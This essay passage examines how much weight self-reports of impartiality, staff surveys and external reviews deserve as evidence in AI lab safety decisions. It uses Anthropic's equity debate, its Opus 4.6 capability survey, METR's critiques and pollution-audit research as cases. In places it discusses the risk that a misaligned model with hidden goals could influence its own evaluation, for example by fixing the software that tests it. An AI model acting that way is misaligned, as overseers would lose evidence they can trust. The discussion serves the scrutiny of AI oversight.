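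These experiments provide little evidence about experts who have worked together for years. Asch's sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and nobody discussed the answers. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) notes that the students at one college often knew members of the majority, but he did not control how well. Long acquaintance might make disagreement easier because colleagues trust one another, or harder because they have more to lose. Murrie and his colleagues expect loyalty to be stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with a lawyer for months instead of 15 minutes, but their experiment did not test this.

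Asch also made sure that the majority was wrong. Experienced colleagues are often right, and a reviewer who gives their views some weight may judge better than one who ignores them. Those views deserve more weight if the colleagues reached them separately. Five colleagues who each examined the evidence provide more support for a conclusion than five who heard it from the same person, but both groups may sound equally convincing in a meeting.

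## What a report of feeling unbiased is worth as evidence

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a grantmaking organization to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude. A reader asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. The reader argued that people who evaluate a model should first make sure that finding it unsafe would not cost them huge sums of money. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who holds equity, replied that he didn't think the equity affected his own decisions much.

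### One employee's reasons

One of Thomas's five reasons came from introspection. When he argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, he did not notice his equity influencing him, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it at those times. The other four concerned his behavior and circumstances.

Thomas had pledged half of his equity to charity, and the decision had felt easy. He reasoned that if he could give up that much money easily, he was unlikely to put his wealth first in decisions about Anthropic, where far more good was at stake per dollar he might lose. He added later that the pledge was legally binding and that he expected to donate most of the rest too. The pledge is probably his best reason, because other people could check it and someone who cared mainly about money would be unlikely to make it. But he made the pledge deliberately, and motivated reasoning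 would affect things he doesn't choose, such as how convincing he finds a test result.

Thomas conceded that money promised to charity can also bias people. But his colleagues held far more equity than he did and wanted to support similar causes, so he thought he would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially even if he owned nothing. If he is right, giving up his shares would do little to make him impartial, but that gives outsiders no extra reason to trust his judgment.

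Thomas also pointed out that he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes if the value of his equity steered his actions. This is a sensible test for greed, since he could have failed it, but a weaker test for unintended bias, which can affect people who aren't pursuing money. His last reason was that he thought people's surroundings distort their views more than equity does. He acknowledged that this doesn't directly show that giving up equity would be useless.

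Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so never thinking about money was poor evidence that money had no effect. Research on introspection supports this. Thomas agreed that the risk was real and said that was why he had given other reasons. He did not claim to be unbiased, and listed his social environment, his secure and prestigious job and his fear of hurting people's feelings among the pressures on him. But he remained "quite sure" that equity was a tiny part of the problem. He thought he was justified in believing this, though he didn't think readers should believe it based on what they knew about him.

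That is a reasonable position. Unlike his readers, Thomas remembers what he argued for inside the company and what it might have cost. But not feeling influenced gives him no such advantage, because he might feel nothing whether or not his equity affected him. In another comment, he described a similar problem in Anthropic's leaders. He called it implausible that they were conspiring to deceive employees, but thought they might report things selectively in self-serving ways that "don't feel internally like deception".

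### How much one report changes the odds

The value of a report like Thomas's depends on how often biased people would say the same thing. Nobody has measured this for lab staff, so the numbers in this example are only illustrative.

Suppose equity biases exactly half of the 1,000 employees who own it. Of the 500 unbiased employees, 95% would say they notice no influence, while the rest would worry needlessly. If the bias is hard to feel, nearly as many of the biased employees would say the same, perhaps 90%. That makes 475 unbiased and 450 biased employees who report no influence. An outsider who hears this from one of them should lower the estimated chance that she is biased from 50% to about 49% (450 in 925).

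All 925 could be sincere, and 475 of them would be right. The outsider's difficulty is that the other 450 sound just like them.

A report of feeling unbiased is stronger evidence if biased people often notice their bias and admit it. If only 60% of the biased employees reported no influence, 300 of them would make the report, as would 475 unbiased employees, and the chance that someone who made it was biased would fall to about 39%. For that chance to fall to 5%, no more than 25 of the 500 biased employees could report no influence, so unbiased people would have to be 19 times as likely as biased people to do so.

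| Biased employees who would report no influence | Chance of bias after a report of no influence | Chance of bias after an admission of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 67% |
| 60% | 39% | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |

Experiments on introspection give some idea of which row is realistic. Virtually all of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that a stocking's position had affected them, which is close to the first row. The agents who valued E-Settle often admitted to some bias, so the second row may be more realistic when people know that a role or a payment can sway them. Nothing in this research suggests that people detect and admit their biases 95% of the time, as the last row requires.

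The starting estimate of 50% is also arbitrary. With the figures in the first row, someone who started with a 20% estimate of bias would end at 19%, and someone who started at 80% would end at 79%. Two people who disagree about whether an employee is biased should therefore disagree almost as much after she says she feels unbiased.

Facts about behavior can change the estimate more than a report of feeling unbiased. Suppose unbiased employees were twice as likely as biased ones to pledge half their equity to charity, and that the pledge was otherwise unrelated to what they said about their feelings. An outsider who learned of both the pledge and the report of no influence would lower their estimate of the chance of bias from 50% to 32%, almost entirely because of the pledge. So Thomas was right to offer more than his feelings, though nobody knows the true ratio.

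### Why many reports add little to one

If ten colleagues with the same stake all say they notice no influence, their statements may not be independent evidence. Suppose that equity biases either all ten or none, and that 60% of biased people would report no influence. Treating the ten reports as independent would lower the estimated chance of bias from 50% to about 1%.

Several employees' reports of feeling unbiased are unlikely to be independent, because if equity biases people in a way that one of them cannot feel, the others probably cannot feel it either. Suppose that equity biases the staff at 50 of 100 labs, and that at 10 of those 50, nobody can feel the bias, so the staff give the same answers as unbiased people would. With enough reports, an outsider could rule out the 40 labs where some of the staff would have noticed the bias, but could not distinguish the other 10 from the 50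 unbiased labs. Even if a thousand employees at a lab reported feeling unbiased, the chance that they were biased would still be about 10 in 60, or 17%.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found a similar limit for police lineups. The researchers assumed, partly from experiments, that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and 13% of the time if he is innocent. They also assumed a 1% chance that the police had run the lineup badly, for instance by choosing other people who looked nothing like the culprit. In that case, 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect even if he was innocent. If the suspect was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before anyone picked him, the probability of guilt could never reach 95%, however many witnesses unanimously picked him.

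Beyond a certain point, each additional witness who agreed made guilt less likely, because a faulty lineup better explained so much agreement. Even if the police ran only one lineup in 10,000 badly, ten unanimous witnesses provided less evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues point out that under ancient Jewish law, defendants went free if the judges unanimously condemned them to death.

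Unanimity could be suspicious at a lab too. If 5% of unbiased people worry needlessly that their equity biases them, the chance that a hundred of them would all express no worry is less than 1%. An outsider who heard a hundred such answers might suspect that the staff were saying what they thought their colleagues expected.

The same problem affects experts' numerical estimates, such as how likely a model is to cause harm. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts who tend to make the same errors is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent experts. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula, in which J experts with a correlation of ρ between any two of them are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.6, sixteen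 experts are worth 16 / 10, or 1.6. Adding more experts at that correlation cannot raise the figure above 1.67.

A correlation of 0.6 is not unusually high. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6. Some of the agreement may have arisen because the forecasts were accurate, so the errors could have been less correlated than the forecasts.

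Agreement can also make evidence stronger. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) describes two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Either witness alone might seem to be lying, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details separately, so together their accounts can be more convincing than the sum of the two. When colleagues all report feeling unbiased, their agreement adds less, because most people would say so anyway and the colleagues may have discussed the question with one another.

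### Informing and certifying

A person's report of feeling unbiased informs an outsider if it changes how likely the outsider should think bias is. It certifies the person's judgment if it makes bias so unlikely that the outsider can rely on that judgment without any other check. A report that lowers the chance of bias from 50% to 39% informs, but it does not certify much. How low the chance has to be depends on the decision. A lab could accept a 39% chance of bias in whoever chooses its office furniture, but not in whoever decides whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

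Thomas offered his report as information and told readers they were free not to believe him. A lab asks for more when it releases a model based on a holistic judgment and expects the public to accept its confidence in its own impartiality as proof that its interests played no part.

A report of no influence would be even weaker evidence if a lab picked reviewers by asking them whether their equity influences them. A lab might do this because, in the 60% example, someone who admits to influence is much more likely to be biased than someone who doesn't. But once employees learned that admitting influence could lose them a role, fewer would admit it.

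### Statements against interest

An admission of influence can be much better evidence than a denial. In the first row of the table, a denial lowers the chance of bias by about one percentage point, while an admission raises it by 17. Biased employees in that example are twice as likely as unbiased ones to admit influence (10% against 5%), but almost as likely to deny it.

People also have less reason to invent statements that could harm them. US courts generally exclude hearsay, which includes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they say is true. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has quoted an exception for unavailable witnesses. A court may hear a statement that was so damaging to the witness's own financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. If the statement would expose the witness to criminal liability and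 is offered in a criminal case, the court also requires other clear signs that it is trustworthy.

An employee with equity who says a model is too dangerous to release is speaking against her financial interest. She might be wrong, but her shares are unlikely to explain her conclusion. Her warning therefore deserves more weight than an assurance from her that the model is safe.

Carlsmith's post contains several statements against the interests of his new employer, Anthropic. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic has no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. A wish to please Anthropic would not easily explain these statements.

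Carlsmith might still have other motives for his candor. He has long worked among people who worry about AI, and they may respect him for being frank. Outsiders can also misjudge what serves a company. A commenter under his post observed that many people think AI companies warn of extinction because it is good for business, and someone who believes that would see no sacrifice in Carlsmith's warnings. His candor also doesn't show that his other opinions are right. He wrote in the same post that Anthropic should not necessarily shut down on its own, and readers have to judge that view separately.

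### Objections to discounting self-assurance

When a reviewer's conclusion rests on a holistic judgment, outsiders cannot check all of her reasoning, so they have to rely partly on her. Her reliability is then part of the evidence, so it is relevant to ask about her shares. If she had given an argument that others could check, the question would be an attack on her instead of an answer to her argument. For example, if she publishes a test in enough detail for others to rerun it, her shares make no difference to whether they get the same result.

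Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, answers two forms of this objection. Some professionals say they would never let money influence their decisions. Thompson replies, much as Dana does, that a conflict of interest lies in the circumstances, so pointing one out does not accuse anyone. Others say people should judge their decisions and ignore their finances. Thompson argues that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, and those who can may find out too late to prevent the harm. Both replies apply to the release of an AI model, which affects many people who could not assess a risk report.

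A person can acknowledge a conflict of interest without admitting to a bad decision. In an exchange in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Adam Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, about having a financial stake while influencing national policy. Karnofsky answered that he "could still not claim impartiality" even if his wife gave up her equity.

A second objection is that everyone is biased, including the labs' critics. That is true, so a critic's report of feeling impartial is no better evidence of impartiality than an employee's. But not all conflicts of interest are equally serious. According to Thompson, a conflict is worse when the stake is large and lasting, the person has wide discretion, the decision could do great harm, and few independent people can review it. By these standards, a chief executive who owns equity and has the final say on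 a release has a more serious conflict than a critic who can only publish an objection.

Thompson also explains why rules single out money, even though ambition and friendship can bias people too. Money is easier to measure and therefore to regulate fairly. So a rule about shares could make sense even if Thomas is right that an employee's friends distort her judgment more than her shares do.

Defenders of the labs can also point out that insiders know the most. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied the trade-off between reviewers' knowledge and their bias at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists decide which medical research to fund. She focused on committee members who had cited an applicant's work, a sign that the two worked on closely related topics. These reviewers favored projects in their own area, but they were also better at judging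 the quality of those projects, as measured by later citations. Li estimated that excluding them would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

Li's study is good evidence that excluding everyone with a stake can make decisions worse. It does not support trusting insiders' reports of feeling impartial, since the well-informed reviewers were biased. Those reviewers also sat on committees with other scientists, and Li could check their choices against years of citations. They were attached to a field of research, and the study does not show how the balance between their knowledge and their bias would change if they had owned shares in the projects they were judging.

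A reviewer who owns shares in the lab and badly wants to release a model may still be right that it is safe, so outsiders should not infer from her shares that it is dangerous. If she would have approved the model whether or not it was safe, they learn nothing from her approval and should rely on the other evidence. Few reviewers are likely to be that biased. Wishful thinking affects judgment most in close cases, so her approval is still some evidence that the model is not plainly dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a borderline model is safe enough to release.

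## Staff opinion as safety evidence

Frontier labs also rely on their employees' opinions about what a model can do. By February 2026, Anthropic's tests were no longer useful for assessing one dangerous ability, and its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 lacked that ability was the opinions of 16 employees.

### Sixteen people and one question

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, a model crossed a threshold for AI research ability, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could speed up AI development until the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer worked.

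Anthropic had built tests to rule this out. A model that failed them could not replace a researcher, but one that passed might still lack other skills the job requires. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times as fast with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and 190 times with the standard one. On a broader set of research tasks, it scored 0.61, and Anthropic could confidently rule out the threshold only for scores below 0.6.

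Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had reason to, since several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. For example, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

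Anthropic published the original answers in the same document and called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It had not decided in advance how many positive answers would be too many. It said only that it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that had crossed the threshold, so it might have reached the same conclusion with five positive answers out of 16.

The conclusion also made little difference to the safeguards. If the threshold had been crossed, Anthropic would have needed a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic prepared a report on sabotage to meet the second requirement anyway.

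The survey mattered more in the February risk report, where Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". That rating depended mainly on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, and the claim depended mainly on the survey.

### METR's criticisms

Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, identifies several problems with the survey, the most serious of which is the choice of answers. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, although few people would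 call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the wording might lead employees to understate the model's abilities. The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and its opening sentence said that employees' answers were one of the main inputs to the decision. The most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who did expect to see them had to disagree with its premise before answering.

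The follow-up could only lower the number of positive answers, because nobody asked the 11 people who answered "unlikely" to reconsider. Some of them may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder job than the one Anthropic meant. METR added that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, but it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries and rated this a minor issue.

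One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR removed the criticism when it updated the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

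The survey was also small. Even if Anthropic had drawn the 16 people at random and all of them had clearly answered no, about one in six of its technical staff could still have believed the opposite. (If 17% of a large staff would say yes, a random sample of 16 contains nobody who would say so about 5% of the time.)

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing any researcher. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could become much faster and bring the same dangers as full replacement. Even if employees correctly answered that Opus 4.6 could not replace a colleague, Anthropic would learn little about whether it could accelerate research in this way.

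Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared other evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found this evidence meaningful but not sufficient. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original risk report.

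Anthropic could not have had all of this evidence in February, because nobody can observe months of public use before releasing a model. Its conclusion was probably correct, but the survey was not a good enough reason to believe it at the time.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's own research gave it another reason to distrust the survey. In a trial in early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

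The developers had just done the work, and they still misjudged the direction of the effect. This is probably partly because a developer who uses AI on a task never finds out how long it would have taken her without it. She has to guess, and she may base her guess on how easy the work felt. METR could measure the difference for the group because it had randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI.

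The result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. Early in 2026, METR reported that developers were probably working faster with newer tools. It could not reliably measure how much faster, partly because some developers no longer wanted tasks they might have to do without AI. The trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about how a tool affects their own work, even when they have used it that day.

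Employees in Anthropic's survey also estimated how much Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Some of this variation may be real, since AI helps more with some jobs than with others. Without a comparison like METR's, nobody can tell how much of it comes from people misjudging their own productivity.

METR was especially doubtful about asking employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher after three months of improvements. To answer, the employees had to estimate the most anyone could get out of a model that some of them had not used for long.

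### Opinions about models and opinions about oneself

An employee who estimates what Opus 4.6 could do with better tools is comparing the model she has used with one she has not. Similarly, an executive who says her shares did not affect a decision is comparing that decision with the one she would have made without the shares. Both have to imagine one side of the comparison, and sincerity does not help them imagine it correctly.

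Other people can eventually check the employee's estimate by giving the model better tools, or by waiting three months to see what it does. Nobody can check in the same way whether an executive's shares influenced her decision, because that would mean taking the shares away and having her decide again without remembering the first time. Researchers can randomly assign roles to many people and measure the average effect, as Babcock and her colleagues did with the motorcycle case, but the average doesn't show whether a particular executive was influenced.

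The employee judging a model also has better evidence than the executive judging her own motives. The employee may have watched the model fail at a task the day before, while the executive is looking for an influence she might not feel. An opinion about a model therefore deserves more weight than an assurance about one's own motives, even when the same person gives both.

Errors about a model are not evidence of bias. The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI helped them, although they had nothing to gain from their estimates. An Anthropic employee who underestimates Opus 4.6 may have made the same sort of honest error in the other direction. Conversely, METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion does not show that the employees' interests had no effect on their answers.

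Those interests could also bias employees' answers in different directions. An employee who owns shares might want the model to fall below a threshold that brings extra requirements, while one who helped build it might exaggerate its abilities out of pride. Anthropic's survey could not distinguish either influence from an honest assessment.

### The case for asking experts

If Anthropic had ignored its staff and relied on the tests, it would have learned only that Opus 4.6 did well on them. Employees said the model missed simple solutions, had trouble revising a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases, none of which showed in the scores. A model can make one piece of code run 427 times as fast and still have these weaknesses, which are serious in a researcher.

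Records of how staff used the model supported their opinions of it. Anthropic found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level human researcher would have found straightforward. A failed task is better evidence than an opinion about the model, because someone else can look at what went wrong. But people with experience of the work still have to decide which tasks are typical of a researcher's job.

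Anthropic argued that measuring a model's effect on the company's actual research might be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks, and noted that it already relied on expert judgment about biological weapons. For Opus 4.6, more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, tried to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it helped them work faster and cover more literature, but said that it invented citations and could not consistently produce new ideas. A multiple-choice test would probably not have shown that the model was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

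Choosing whom to survey is difficult. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the people who used its models most. These people know the models best, but they may use them heavily because their work is unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, the company deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure, some of whom probably had less experience with the model. A larger survey could include both groups and report their answers separately.

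METR asked Anthropic to survey more staff in neutral language, report how long respondents had used the model, and track other signs of faster progress, such as more efficient algorithms. These changes would make the survey more informative, but they would not show whether employees' interests had affected their answers.

A lab can also decide what to do when neither tests nor experts can settle the question. Anthropic acted partly as though Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold by preparing the sabotage report for it, so the accuracy of 16 people's opinions mattered less. This approach would be harder to follow if crossing a threshold meant delaying a release for months.

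### Later models

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. By then it had reworded the threshold to concern whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), its abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research and concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that the model had not crossed the threshold.

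The survey was one of several sources of evidence about Mythos Preview. Anthropic also gave examples of where the model fell short of its research staff, tracked the pace of improvement across models, and had outsiders test the model. This was broader evidence than it had for Opus 4.6, but the conclusion required a harder judgment. To decide why progress has accelerated, someone has to estimate how fast it would have been without AI, and the developers in METR's study got the same kind of estimate wrong.

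The Next Web reported that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's main software, and the company's clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because the current threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress.

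The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

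Both descriptions of 1.97 are correct, but the estimate is too rough to show whether the true value is above or below two. A reader who sees only "not yet" might think the company was sure. That wording would come more naturally to an employee who wanted the model to fall below the threshold, but also to one who was simply reporting that the estimate was below it.

In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

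METR also investigated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the findings. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous 12 months, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Cotra concluded from these findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, while the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

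Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI was now making them about 12 times as fast. Cotra explains how this could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the methods used, and AI mostly speeds up the search for better methods. To double overall progress, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If computing power and researchers' labor matter about equally in that search, the rate of improvement grows only with the square root of labor speed, so labor would have to become four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimated that labor would have to become about 10 times as fast.

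The staff's figure of 12 is close to this, but the match is only weak evidence that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain and says that much higher or lower figures are plausible, so staff could have given quite different answers and still seemed roughly right. A randomized trial like the one in 2025 would be a stronger check, but it would require Anthropic's researchers to do some tasks without AI.

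METR's finding rests partly on expert opinion too. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff on the investigation judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be interpreted in several ways. METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, so readers largely have to trust its judgment. METR does not sell the models it evaluates, which removes one reason to doubt that judgment, but its staff can misjudge ambiguous evidence as easily as anyone else.

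### Claude's review of Anthropic's report

For the August risk report, Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, for an opinion. It gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. Claude reviewed the misalignment assessment, not the part about automated research. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

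Claude began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since the assessment it had to judge was about Claude models like itself. It found the assessment mostly accurate and frank, but criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some of the tests had leaked into the training data.

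Claude also objected that Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. It argued that Anthropic could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. It included Claude's review in the published report.

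Naming the conflict did not make Claude's praise more reliable. The assessment was about whether models like Claude might have hidden goals, and a model with such goals could have written the same opening sentence and compliments. Outsiders should give the praise little weight, for much the same reason that they should give little weight to an employee's report of feeling unbiased.

The criticisms are more useful because they made the report look worse and Anthropic's staff could check them against the company's records. Outsiders still cannot judge whether the redacted incident was as important as Claude thought. They also have to consider that Anthropic chose the reviewer, set the question and controlled what appeared in the report, though it did publish objections it could have left out.

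Claude also disclosed that the decision to change the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic explained in the report that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it uncertain. Expert judgment made the company's verdict more cautious than its written argument. Readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said how many people disagreed and why.

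Anthropic had already described a related problem in February. Under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested the model and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this to influence its own evaluation. It considered the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals, but that finding could have relied in part on tests the model had helped to fix.

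In October, outside reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also examined the August misalignment assessment, on behalf of METR. Their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. They did not share Claude's conflict of interest, but they could not search Anthropic's messages and code for what the report had left out.

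## Independent review

External review, in which people outside a lab assess its argument that a model is safe, is an obvious replacement for self-assurance. Reviewers can check the argument without knowing whether the lab's executives are biased, and they can point out weak evidence even if the executives sincerely believe that their shares had no effect on them.

But reviewers can acquire a stake too. The agents who valued E-Settle favored their clients even when they were paid a fixed fee, and forensic experts' scores differed depending on which side's lawyer they had met for 15 minutes. The value of a review depends on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer sees, who controls publication and what happens after a negative finding.

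### How a review can fail

A company that chooses its own reviewer can look for a lenient one. Suppose each qualified reviewer has a 30% chance of approving a particular unsound safety case. If the company asks three of them independently and publishes only the most favorable answer, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The executives may do this in good faith, believing that the critics misunderstood the case.

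A reviewer who is paid by the company has a reason to be easy to work with, since the company may hire them again. Refusing fees does not remove the problem if the reviewer still needs the company's permission to use its models and talk to its staff. What the company permits also limits what the reviewer can find. A reviewer who sees only a finished report may correctly judge that its conclusions follow from its evidence, but never learn of an incident it left out.

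Companies that control whether reviews are published can hide the critical ones, which matter most. Suppose 100 companies commission reviews, and half of their safety cases are sound. Reviewers approve 45 of the 50 sound cases and 15 of the 50 unsound ones. If every company suppresses criticism, the public sees only the 60 approvals. These are as reliable as before, because 45 of them are still correct. But the other 40 companies, 35 of which have unsound cases, look as if they were never reviewed. Control over publication does less harm when outsiders know that a review is under way, because they will notice if it never appears.

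Finally, a company may read a critical review and carry on as planned. The criticism may still embarrass the company or help its dissenters, but it restrains the company only if someone has the power to act on it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on repairing these weaknesses comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

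Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditors. As safeguards, a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams must renew their certification every two years, and the regulator can decertify auditors who file inaccurate reports.

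These protections did not work. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- They chose each plant's auditor at random from the certified firms that volunteered.
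- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which was enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

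Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants that had stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Follow-up visits |
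|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported that about 85% of readings were within the limits, compared with 56% in the follow-up visits. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

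About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the overall reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14.

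The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. More honest reports probably changed the plants' behavior because the regulator had the power to act on those reports.

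The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign that change at random. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, paying auditors from a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

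An auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false, so the experiment is better evidence about corruption than about motivated reasoning. Some of the changes should work against both. A follow-up visit exposes a wrong reading whatever its cause, and random assignment means that auditors don't owe their jobs to the client. Paying auditors for accuracy may help less with unintended bias, since cash rewards did not remove it in the motorcycle or E-Settle experiments.

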